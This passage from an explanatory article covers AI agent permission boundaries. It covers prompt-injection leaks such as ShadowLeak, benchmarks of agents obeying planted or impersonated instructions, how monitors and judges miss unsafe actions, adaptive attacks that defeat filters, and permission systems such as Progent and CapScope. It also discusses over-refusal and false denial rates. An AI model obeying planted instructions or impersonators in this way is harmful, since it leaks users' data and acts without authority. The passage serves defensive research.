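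Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and other catalogues listed it in June as an information disclosure vulnerability. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, so the evidence comes from a demonstration by researchers. Another demonstration, ShadowLeak, produced a similar leak from ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Because that agent runs on OpenAI's servers, a company monitoring its own computers might not have seen the outgoing request.

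Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to keep Copilot from using outside mail in certain contexts. Using that option restores a boundary, but Copilot may miss a customer's message that the employee needs.

### Redaction and data minimisation

Keeping outside mail away from Copilot is an example of data minimisation, which means using or passing on only the data a task needs. Redaction removes sensitive items from a text before it reaches a reader. Both can prevent leaks, but they can also withhold information the recipient needs.

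Redaction works best on items with a fixed form, such as card numbers, which the agents in AgentCIScope already protected better than most. It can't use a pattern to find information such as a mention of a job interview. Dong and colleagues built a reference monitor that searches each tool call for exact protected values and for conversions registered in advance, such as an income turned into a product tier. In a small test, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and let three authorized ones through, but it would miss a paraphrase. The researchers present the test only as a check that the software works.

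Software that redacts the same information for every recipient would also remove the designer's bank details from the accountant's copy of the invoice. To avoid this false denial, the software needs information about who will read the text and why.

Liu argues that redacting the finished answer comes too late because the model has already read the secret. This standard is strict, since the model's knowing about the interview doesn't harm Maya unless Tom learns of it too. But it is easier to enforce, because software can check exactly whether a stored note entered the context window, while it cannot reliably recognise every way a model might hint at the note's contents.

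Minimisation can happen before the model reads anything. The AirGapAgent system, for example, limits an agent to data relevant to its task, as *Loyal Agents* describes. But *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that needed and unneeded information are often too entangled to separate strictly. In the hiring example, the background check was in the same material as the interview status, so a person or another system would have had to separate them before the agent read it. A model could do this, but it might make the same mistake as the agent.

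Tom's question is easier because a calendar service can return only "free" or "busy", so the assistant never sees the interview and can't reveal it. But if Tom asks whether Maya could move her appointment, the assistant can't see whether it is a job interview or a haircut, and has to ask her.

Harmless answers can also combine to reveal a secret. Nissenbaum retells a story in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person who confessed to him was a murderer. Another guest later says that he was the priest's first confessor. Neither statement names the murderer, but anyone who hears both can identify him. In the same way, Tom might learn from the assistant that Maya is busy on Thursday at three, and from a friend at another firm that the firm is interviewing someone from Tom's office at that time. Maya could prevent this by hiding her free hours from Tom, but then he couldn't use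 the assistant to arrange a meeting with her.

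## How are permission boundaries tested, and what do the scores show?

A good test of a permission boundary counts wrong refusals as well as leaks, because an agent that avoids leaks by hiding Maya's free hours from Tom is making a different error. The two-week OpenClaw study could not measure how often either error occurs, because its participants improvised. Benchmarks can, because they give many agents the same fixed tasks. However, most agent security benchmarks test whether an agent resists hostile text, and only a few test whether it can tell who is allowed to request what.

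### Building a test from Maya's table

To find out whether Maya's assistant follows her table, a tester could vary five features of a request.

| Feature | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Requester | Maya, Tom, the supplier |
| Claimed identity | The requester's own name, or Maya's |
| Channel | Private chat, group chat, email |
| Action | Tell the requester, forward to someone else |
| Data item | Free hours, appointment details, invoices |

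Combining them in every possible way gives 90 requests, since Maya can't impersonate herself. The combinations help locate a fault. If Tom gets the appointment details only when he uses Maya's name, authentication has failed. If he also gets them under his own name, the assistant isn't checking authorization. The result can also depend on the channel. In the OpenClaw study, Ash refused the false "Chris" in one channel and obeyed him in another, so a test of the first channel alone would have missed the failure.

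A test should pair each forbidden request with a permitted one that is as similar as possible. For example, Maya and Tom might both ask, in the same words, what is on Maya's calendar on Thursday at three. The assistant should answer Maya and refuse Tom. An agent that answers everyone or refuses everyone gets only half of the requests right. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) recommends pairs that differ in a single attribute relevant to the policy, and a written record of the requester, approver, resource, action, recipient and purpose for each task.

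*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole operation fixed, including details such as the amount of a payment, and changes only the evidence that someone authorized it. For example, a refund is permitted while a delegation is active and forbidden once the delegation is withdrawn. The paper's benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, has 50 scenarios, each with two permitted and two forbidden versions. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 versions and agreed on 186, so even specialists sometimes interpret a written permission differently.

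A test of impersonation needs a comparison run without the false identity. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, added false claims of ownership or delegated access to 73 requests that the assistant should have refused. The two small models tested already disclosed so much without these claims that impersonation could hardly increase disclosure. Its effect can be measured only on a model that normally withholds some information.

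### Four rates

Test results usually come as some combination of four rates.

| Rate | What the tester counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Attacks that achieve the attacker's goal | All attacks tried |
| Disclosure | Runs in which a protected item reaches someone who may not have it | All runs that put a protected item at risk |
| False denial | Authorized requests that the agent refuses | All authorized requests |
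| Task completion | Legitimate tasks that the agent finishes correctly | All legitimate tasks |

An attack can fail and still cause a disclosure, as when Doug refused to arrange a meeting for a stranger but revealed its owner's email address. Task completion can also fall when an agent hasn't wrongly refused a request, for example if the calendar service crashes while the agent is trying to answer Tom.

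A combined score can hide these differences. *ClawsBench* (2026) scores its safety tasks from −1 to 1, with negative scores for harm such as forwarding confidential data. An agent that does one task perfectly and causes a serious leak in the next could have the same average as an agent that achieves nothing in either.

The number of runs in the "out of" column can affect a result as much as the agent's behaviour does. Some benchmarks leave out runs in which the agent got stuck before it reached the risky request. Leaving them out makes sense for judging the agent's caution, but it gives a higher rate than counting every run would.

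### AgentDojo, OpenAgentSafety and SafeClawBench

AgentDojo, introduced in 2024, tests prompt injection using 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging (*ShellBench*, 2026). Each run pairs a legitimate task with an attacker's goal, placed in something the agent will read, such as an email. A program then uses the tool calls and the resulting state of the simulated accounts to decide whether the attack succeeded (*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, 2026). A separate check determines whether the agent completed the user's task.

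Researchers still use AgentDojo widely, and that paper ran it on 13 models. But its tasks are short by current standards, averaging only three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026). Its attacks are also fixed, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed attacks often make a defence look stronger than it is. Even a perfect score can be misleading. In some trials for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded, but the agents had often only postponed a payment whose details were incomplete.

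In AgentDojo, the attacker can only plant text, and the person giving the task is always legitimate. The benchmark therefore does not test what an agent would do if Tom asked for Maya's mail.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a working command line, files, a browser and local copies of office websites. Other language models played colleagues and customers, some with hidden aims. In one of the 356 tasks, a fired employee asked the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did so. In another, customers talked agents into giving discounts that nobody had authorized.

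In runs where the agent reached the risky point, a model judging the transcripts found unsafe behaviour 49.1% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest rate among seven models, and 72.7% of the time for o3-mini, the highest. By the judge's count, agents never reached that point in 35% to 49% of tasks. If those runs count as harmless, the rates fall to about 30% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 41% for o3-mini. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results describe an older generation of agents. The benchmark mainly varies people's intentions rather than their permissions, and someone who means well may still have no right to read another person's mail.

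*SafeClawBench* has 436 hostile tasks for OpenClaw and two related platforms. Its highest attack success rate was 69%. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeClawArena, which has 406 tasks and appears to be another version of the same benchmark. Each task runs on a copy of the real platform. The researchers plant passwords and keys that contain unique marker strings, and a program searches for those strings in nine places, including replies, outgoing messages, memory files and logs.

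Attack success rates in the 406-task version ranged from 20.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw and NemoClaw. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on those two platforms, whichever model the agent used. A plugin's code runs inside the gateway and never passes through the model, so a test of the model alone would not have detected these attacks.

Two measures of the same runs can also diverge. In the 146 tasks about credentials leaving the system, Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw had an attack success rate of 8.2% and an average security score of 0.67, where 1 means no leak. If only 8.2% of the tasks had involved any leak, the average would have been at least about 0.92. The attack success rate must therefore leave out many partial leaks that the security score includes.

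Niu and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so their benchmark does not vary who makes the request either. Because every task is hostile, the scores do not measure how often an agent refuses legitimate work.

### Checking the outcome or judging the transcript

A program can check the system's final state for concrete effects, such as a missing file or a password in an outgoing message. It gives the same result every time, regardless of any persuasive wording in the transcript, but it detects only what its author specified. Searching for exact strings works well for passwords, which are useless unless copied exactly, but it misses paraphrases, such as a remark to Tom that Maya was "exploring opportunities elsewhere".

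A language model that reads the transcript can recognise such a hint and failed attempts. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with human verdicts on 192 runs.

| Method | Privacy violations it caught | Share of its alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 33.3% | 100% |
| Model as judge | 94.5% | 92.0% |
| Alarm if either one objects | 100% | 93.8% |

The program raised no false alarms but missed two thirds of the violations. Combining the methods worked best here, though it raised a few false alarms.

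Model judges did much worse in OpenAgentSafety than in CoSec. Human reviewers rated 71.7% of a random sample of GPT-4o's runs unsafe, while the judge, GPT-4.1, rated only 35.9% unsafe. It often missed cases in which the agent made the tool calls without saying it would comply. CoSec's verifier may have done better partly because it had a list of the protected values and the people allowed to receive them. Results can also depend on the choice of judge. In *MemArena*, one judge found that Mistral-7B leaked in 99.1% of cases, and another found that it leaked in 82.6%.

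Two methods can give the same overall rate of unsafe behaviour but classify individual runs differently. In OpenAgentSafety, the judge and the program both gave Claude Sonnet 4 a rate of 49.06%, but in 15% of tasks the judge passed a run in which the program found actual harm.

An agent's written reply is also a poor guide to what it does. Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeClawBench*, a different benchmark with the same name, gave five models 600 hostile tasks in two forms. In one, the prompt only described the tools and a model judged the reply. In the other, the tools worked in a sandbox and a program checked for harmful changes. Across four sets of safety instructions, the sandbox runs did harm 347 times, and in 291 of those cases the matching written reply had passed. The two forms used separate calls to the models with different prompts, so the judge did not necessarily make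 291 mistakes, but the written test clearly could not replace the sandbox.

Checks of the final state can also mislead, because an action that never happened looks the same whether the agent refused it or malfunctioned. Jing and colleagues asked the model Qwen3.5-9B to review operations and explain its decisions in a fixed format. In one run, none of the 80 forbidden operations went through, but the model refused only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, the software could not read the model's answer and blocked the operation by default. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went ahead. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, 71 of the permitted operations went ahead, and the forbidden ones were all still blocked.

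Even a program's verdict depends on what its author decided to count, as with Leong's three scoring rules for deletions.

### Tests that vary identity or role

CoSec is one of the few benchmarks that change people's roles during a scenario. It places an agent in several groups, such as a health support group and a workplace team, and tests whether information from one reaches people in another. The groups stay fixed in 112 of its 208 scenarios, and in the other 96 they change just before the test, for example when someone joins, leaves, or gains or loses a role.

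The 13 combinations of model and agent software disclosed protected information in between 29.3% and 96.2% of scenarios. Twelve of them completed more than 85% of the legitimate tasks, so a high completion rate did not mean that an agent protected information well. Disclosure averaged 66.8% after someone joined a group and 47.1% after someone left. It was also higher after promotions than demotions, and after mergers than splits. This may be because agents treat wider collaboration as permission to share older information, although joining Maya's team wouldn't entitle anyone to read her past mail.

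CoSec's main measures do not include how often people entitled to the protected item are wrongly denied it. CoSec also groups impersonation with urgency and false claims of permission, so that category's average (59.9%) does not isolate the effect of identity spoofing.

AuthorizationPairs measures false denials. The larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, made the right decision in all 160 test cases. On a harder set of 1,215 requests under formal access policies, it wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, allowed 72 of 80 forbidden operations, probably because an unauthorized refund doesn't look harmful in itself. But in each case the model makes a single decision about a ready-made operation and is given the evidence of permission. An agent in use would have to find that evidence and establish who is speaking, perhaps over many steps.

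The access-control test by Yang and colleagues covered false claims of identity and wrongful refusals of permitted requests. Names appeared only as text in the prompt, so it could not test whether an agent checks the account behind a name. None of these tests combines real accounts, several channels, working tools and a matching permitted request for every forbidden one.

### How much a clean score proves

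Suppose Maya's assistant refuses all 300 forbidden requests in a test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an agent has no failures in 300 trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.99% would still have about a 5% chance of passing every trial. The 95% upper bound after a run with no failures is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

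A 1% failure rate may be tolerable if Tom asks an improper question once a month. Over 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%.

Even a low rate of wrong refusals can block many requests, because most requests are legitimate. If 1% of 10,000 requests are unauthorized, a check that stops 95% of those and wrongly refuses 3% of the rest will stop 95 unauthorized requests and refuse 297 legitimate ones.

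| | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unauthorized requests | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 authorized requests | 297 | 9,603 |

About three out of four refusals are wrong. The same check would look excellent in a paired test with 100 authorized and 100 unauthorized requests, where it would make 95 correct refusals and 3 wrong ones. Paired tests are the right way to measure the two error rates, but an owner then has to apply those rates to the mix of requests the agent will actually receive. In this example, wrong refusals would outnumber correct ones if the check refused more than about 0.96% of authorized requests. Jing and colleagues warn that users who repeatedly get false denials may switch a check off or grant broader permissions.

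The first calculation also requires 300 independent trials, and repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. In the extreme case where each scenario always turns out the same way, running ten scenarios thirty times each provides only ten pieces of evidence, and the upper bound after a clean result would be about 26% instead of 1%. Tasks that share a template cause a milder form of this problem. OpenAgentSafety, for instance, derives its 356 tasks from 80 originals. Jing and colleagues therefore keep all versions of a scenario together when they test whether a difference is statistically significant.

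### Attackers who adapt

The 87% figure assumes independent attempts, but attackers learn from refusals. Suppose only one of 100 ways of phrasing a request works. Someone who picks a phrasing at random each time has a 1% chance of success per attempt and an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Someone who never repeats a failed phrasing will find the one that works within 100 attempts, and can then use it every time.

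Stopping every fixed attack in a test shows only that a defence works against similar attacks. Ma and colleagues replaced AgentDojo's fixed attack text with attacks that another language model revised after learning only whether each attempt had worked. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini let 28.0% of the revised attacks succeed. They also cite work in which attackers with full knowledge of the defences raised their success rate back above 90% against many of them.

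A defence that passes one adaptive test can still fail a later one. This happened earlier in image recognition research, where one study broke thirteen defences that their designers had already tested against adapting attackers.

Attacks in the AutoDojo tests also succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, without naming an action. A test with only precise instructions would miss this weakness, and people often delegate tasks without spelling out each step.

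An adaptive tester of a permission boundary should vary the channel and the claimed identity as well as the wording. A useful report would state how many attempts the tester had, what feedback the tester got after each one, and how the success rate rose with the number of attempts.

Dependence between attempts can also help the owner. If flawless software outside the model blocks payments for Tom whatever he writes, his two-hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than his first.

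## How can an agent be limited to the access its task needs?

Software that blocks payments for Tom, whatever he writes, works only as well as the policy it enforces. A person or program has to decide which of the assistant's powers each request may use, and there are four common models for making that decision.

| Permission model | What determines access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | The agent's job, settled at setup | Every task gets the access of the most demanding one |
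| Inherited access | The user the agent works for | The agent can do everything the user can, whatever the task |
| Access computed for each task | The request, before work starts | The estimate can be too wide or too narrow |
| Policy check on each tool call | The details of the call | The rules may be wrong or incomplete |

Companies have long used fixed roles to decide what employees can access. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, explains that they accepted the excess access this gave because nobody could work out new permissions for each task an employee did. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can at least try to work out the permissions each one needs.

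Most users can do far more than any one task requires, so an agent that inherits its user's access usually has more than it needs, even though it can never exceed what the user can do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories, using a common type of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools.

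The check on each tool call can enforce limits from any of the other models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits several common frameworks for building agents and reports that, by default, they control which tools an agent has but do not check whether a particular call is authorized.

### Tom books a meeting

The models work best together. A request should be able to use only what the requester, the agent and the task all permit:

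E = R ∩ A ∩ T

The agent's effective access, *E*, is the overlap of what the requester may do (*R*), what the owner lets the agent do (*A*), and what the task needs (*T*). Suppose Tom asks Maya's assistant to book half an hour with her on Thursday.

| Permission | Tom (R) | Assistant (A) | Task (T) | Result (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See when Maya is free on Thursday | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Send Maya an invitation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
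| Add the meeting to Maya's calendar | no | yes | yes | no |
| See when Tom is free | yes | no | yes | no |
| See when Maya is free next month | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pay with the company card | no | yes | no | no |

The assistant can find a free half hour and send Maya an invitation, but it can't book the meeting because Maya's table of permissions doesn't let Tom write in her calendar. Tom has to tell the assistant when he is free because it can't see his calendar. If Maya gets tired of accepting invitations, she can add a row that lets colleagues fill her free hours. She can also approve this one booking, in which case the assistant takes that step on her authority, not Tom's.

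When Maya herself makes the request, *R* includes everything in her table, so *T* provides most of the restriction. If she asks for a summary of her mail, an invoice in it could contain a hidden instruction to make a payment. She and the assistant both have access to the company card, so only the limit set by the task prevents that payment.

In an article for The Hacker News, the security company Wing Security describes what happens when *R* is missing. A marketing team shares an agent with its own account and broad access to customer data. John, a new employee with deliberately limited permissions, asks it to analyse why customers leave. The agent gives him detailed records on specific customers that he could not have opened himself. The request reached the database under the agent's account, so the database checked *A* but not *R*. Its logs also name the agent instead of John, which makes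 the disclosure harder to discover.

The article only illustrates the failure, since it names no company and Wing Security sells tools for this problem. An account that serves many people without a check on who is asking is badly configured, so the article's claim that nothing was misconfigured seems too generous. The agent could query the database with John's credentials, or a monitor could apply John's limits before the query ran through the shared account.

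### Where to set the limit

A permission such as "use the mailbox" is too coarse for Tom's request. Software can narrow access at five levels:

- **Tools.** The assistant gets the calendar and mail tools for this task, but not the payment tool.
- **Calls.** It may send one invitation, within the next ten minutes, and only after looking up Maya's free hours.
- **Arguments.** The recipient has to be Maya and the date has to be Thursday.
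- **Returned data.** The calendar service answers "free" or "busy" and leaves out the appointment.
- **Sub-agents.** A second agent that only compares times gets no access to mail.

Limiting only which tools an agent can use may still leave it with much more access than its task needs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, compared their system with a filter that removes unneeded tools before the agent starts. The filter let more attacks succeed and interfered with more legitimate tasks, because it can only allow a tool for every recipient or remove it entirely.

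Limits on the number of calls and how long a permission lasts are not enough either. *AgentCap* (2026) reports that, in a small controlled test, a system with only those limits let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. The AgentCap system, which also tracked the workflow's progress and where the data came from, blocked all three malicious calls and still completed the intended work.

Software can also change a tool call instead of refusing it. *ToolMinimize* (2026) removes personal data from a call's arguments when the task does not need it. Its evaluation used simulations of four language models, so it does not show how well the method works with real ones.

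### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

Progent is a reference monitor in which each rule names a tool and the permitted values of its arguments. It blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules, but ordinary software enforces them.

In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says, so nobody can tell from the request which tools the task will require.

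1. The policy model writes an initial policy from the request alone. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks the agent to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes three more tools. Because this would widen the agent's access, it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack account. A new policy permits messages to that account only. This narrows access, so the software applies it automatically.
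4. The agent reads 20 recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to send the email, and the monitor blocks the call because no rule permits it.
5. The agent receives an error message, carries on and posts the summary.

By step 4, the policy contains these rules:

| Tool | Allowed when |
|---|---|
| Search emails | The sender and subject match the user's request |
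| Read emails | The agent asks for the 20 most recent |
| Look up Slack account | Always |
| Send Slack message | The recipient is the user |

The policy model reads the hostile email too, so it might propose a rule that allows forwarding. For this reason, Progent compares each proposed policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that a policy allows, the software accepts the change automatically only when

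A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, searches for such a call. A proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one still needs approval.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o in the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%. On ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

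To imitate a careless user, the researchers had the software approve every expansion, so these results do not test the guarantee against silent widening. The reduction to 1.0% therefore came from the policy model writing sensible rules. Without later updates, the initial policy cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so the reviewer was not constantly interrupted.

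AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and attackers who adapt may succeed more often. In these tests, Progent also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task, so the results provide little evidence about limiting what an agent can read.

Progent assumes that the person giving the task is honest, so it would not stop Tom unless Maya added his limits. She could add them in a permanent policy that takes priority over the one written for each task. But if the permanent policy explicitly allows a call, Progent carries it out without checking the task's policy, which might forbid it. Maya should therefore write Tom's limits as prohibitions.

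### CapScope: different permissions for each agent

Agents that share a task often need different access. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that divide up their work.

In their example, a developer asks for a fix to login code that is failing its tests. A main agent coordinates the work, a "runner" runs the tests and a "patcher" edits the code. An attacker has planted a message in the test output asking for a change to a security key in an ordinary source file. The change would let the attacker forge logins.

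CapScope handles the task as follows:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate call to a language model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It proposes permissions for the whole task. Here, they cover reading the project, writing in its source folder and running two checking programs.
2. Ordinary software checks the proposal and freezes it. Later text cannot add to it.
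3. The main agent requests permissions for each helper, and the software grants only those within the frozen set. The runner may read the test folder and run one checking program. Only the patcher may write source code.
4. The runner reads the planted message and tries to change the key. The monitor blocks the call because the runner has no permission to write anything.

A single policy for the whole task would have allowed the change, since repairing the code requires write access to the source folder.

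Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs. They placed hostile text in five kinds of material, including documentation and test output, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 75 runs per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
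| One policy for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped because the attacks used ordinary actions that the task didn't need. A policy written for the task helped more, but still let 44% of the attacks through. With CapScope, the model still attempted the hostile action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the monitor let it through in only 3.

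All three successful attacks came from a file of instructions that the main agent loads automatically. Hostile text can influence which permissions the main agent requests for a helper, and the software cannot reject the request if those permissions are in the frozen set.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial estimate left out the permission to edit the code. In two others, the runner found the right repair but it never reached the patcher. The remaining three ended with working code but ran out of time. Agents spent part of the extra time under CapScope repeating calls that the monitor had already refused.

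The experiment used one model and small, well-defined repairs, so larger projects may produce more missing permissions. CapScope does not protect secrets. Some search commands can read outside the agent's permitted folders, and a permitted testing program runs whatever code the project contains.

### Predicting access from a task description

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation measures how accurately software can estimate the access a task needs. It uses 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, and each task is labeled with the minimum permissions it requires. The 15 possible permissions include reading a database and sending mail outside the company.

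The system grants a permission only if the department's role includes it and a classifier predicts from the task description that the task needs it. A set of prohibitions then removes dangerous combinations, such as database access together with the ability to send web requests, unless company policy authorizes them for the department. Noyan trained the classifier, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 tasks and tested it on another 100.

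The measure of excess access gives each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and the weights add up to 31. The table shows the share of this total that each arrangement removed, compared with granting all 15 permissions to every task.

| Arrangement | Risk-weighted access removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
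| Role and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role, classifier and prohibitions | 84.4% | 23% |

Access fitted to the task is much narrower than access fitted to the role. When the role and classifier were used together, the permissions left for a task averaged 4.85 points, of which only about half a point was unnecessary.

The last column shows the serious problem. The measure of access removed counts needed permissions as well as unneeded ones, so a system that grants nothing would score 100%. Noyan decided before the experiment that a system fit for practical use must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission and have an average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed. No tested version met both conditions. At its standard setting, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model that saw only six examples, left 11% of tasks without a needed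 permission and gave 42% of tasks a permission they did not need. The small classifier gave unneeded permissions in 23% of tasks at the same setting.

Noyan attributes the remaining errors mainly to coarse permissions. "Read the database" covers both harmless and sensitive records, and this permission made up a quarter of the unnecessary grants. Splitting it would probably help. But the missing permissions were spread almost evenly over twelve kinds, so finer categories may not help much with tasks that could not finish.

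The prohibitions added nothing on the test tasks, though they may still be useful as a backup. An attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant too much, and then only the role and the prohibitions limit the agent's access. In that case, the prohibitions reduced risk-weighted access by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments. They also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks, because the software removed permissions from the whole role before it knew which ones a task would use. Checking the combinations as the agent works would avoid most of this blocking, but Noyan did not test it.

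The evaluation measures how well software predicts labels for one invented company. No agent carried out any of the tasks and no attacker tried to misuse the permissions, so the 84.4% is not a reduction in successful attacks.

### Tasks that are too vague

If Maya says "sort out my trip to Lisbon", nobody can list in advance the exact permissions the assistant will need, because it doesn't yet know which airline she will use or whether she needs a hotel. The missing permissions in Noyan's test suggest that this is hard even with more specific requests.

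A task may have more than one smallest set of permissions. The assistant could learn which hotels Maya likes from her old mail or her card statements. Either would be enough, and neither permission includes the other, so "the least access" does not determine which one it should have. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem in published lists of permissions. It notes that the paper on MiniScope, a system that selects permissions by minimising a cost, does not discuss whether the system's best answer is unique.

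The objection rules out fixing exact permissions at the start, but an agent can begin with less access than it will eventually need. Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorization, in which the owner permits limited exploration and the agent then looks for a plan that fits within its existing permissions. If there is none, it asks for a specific extension. For the Lisbon trip, Maya's assistant could start by reading her travel dates and searching for flights. Once she has chosen one, she could permit a single payment to that airline, up to the price shown.

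Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose a similar approach for permissions that change during a task. A language model suggests short-lived permissions based on what the agent is currently trying to do, and a fixed program checks them before they take effect.

This works less well for a task with no clear end, such as "look after my inbox". Its stages would repeat every day, so Maya would have to either keep approving the same requests or give the assistant standing access, which in practice would be a fixed role.

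### What a 93% approval rate means

Staged permissions depend on someone deciding when to extend them. Parkinson and colleagues are concerned about this and cite Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. By default, the agent asked before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic wrote that frequent prompts lead people to stop paying close attention.

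In August 2026, Anthropic gave a higher figure, 97%, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't show that people approve carelessly. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Someone who approved 93% would refuse many harmless commands and might still miss the dangerous one. The approval rate does suggest that most prompts interrupt users unnecessarily.

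A better test is to plant a dangerous command and check whether it is caught. Hyrax, a software vendor, summarises such a test from Anthropic's study. Human testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is much stronger evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. The automatic classifier that replaces most prompts in auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, but still missed about one in nine. Both results come from a company testing its own product.

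The same study found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. They may read a plan more carefully than a single command, or plans may contain more to disagree with. It seems sensible to ask people about a few consequential decisions and let software handle the rest. Progent does this by asking only about changes that expand the agent's access.

If a hidden instruction has taken over an agent, its explanation of why it needs more access can't be trusted. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the request for access to use facts recorded by the software that issues permissions, such as the original task and the resources requested. The request also has to reach someone who can authorize the action, whereas the OpenClaw agent Ash asked the wrong person for confirmation.

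### Elastic least privilege

An agent can avoid some requests for permission by choosing a different plan. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that can prepare a report on its own computer or send the records to an outside service. A system that trims the permissions of the second plan will never discover that the first needs no disclosure at all. They suggest that the agent look for a good enough plan *π* whose required permissions *A(π)* fit within the permissions *G* it already has:

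A(π) ⊆ G

Unprompted, agents do not reliably choose tools with only the access a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more access than necessary over 30% of the time.

Under a proposal called elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily gain more, up to a limit its owner sets. Extra access uses up a budget that slowly refills, and the agent can see how much of the budget a plan would use before choosing it. The extra access ends when its time expires or the budget runs out.

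The price per minute is

ρ = s × Σ h w

The weight *w* is 1 for permission to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how many of three risky elements the session has involved: untrusted text, private data, and a way to send information out or change something. It is 1.5 with one element and 3 with two. Under the proposal, no session may combine all three, whatever the agent's budget.

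In the worked example, an agent has been reading untrusted public comments on GitHub when its owner asks it to repair a public project. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds the second risky element, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240 units. The agent instead reads for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for six minutes and gives both back. This uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the repeated request.

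In another example, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository a minute. Each loan uses more of its budget than the last, and it doesn't have enough left for the ninth. The ban on combining all three elements stops it from publishing anything.

These numbers come from a short simulation with values chosen to illustrate the idea, and nobody has tested the proposal on real agents. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but not the harm it can do in that time. A hostile instruction could also use up the budget and leave the agent unable to do legitimate work.

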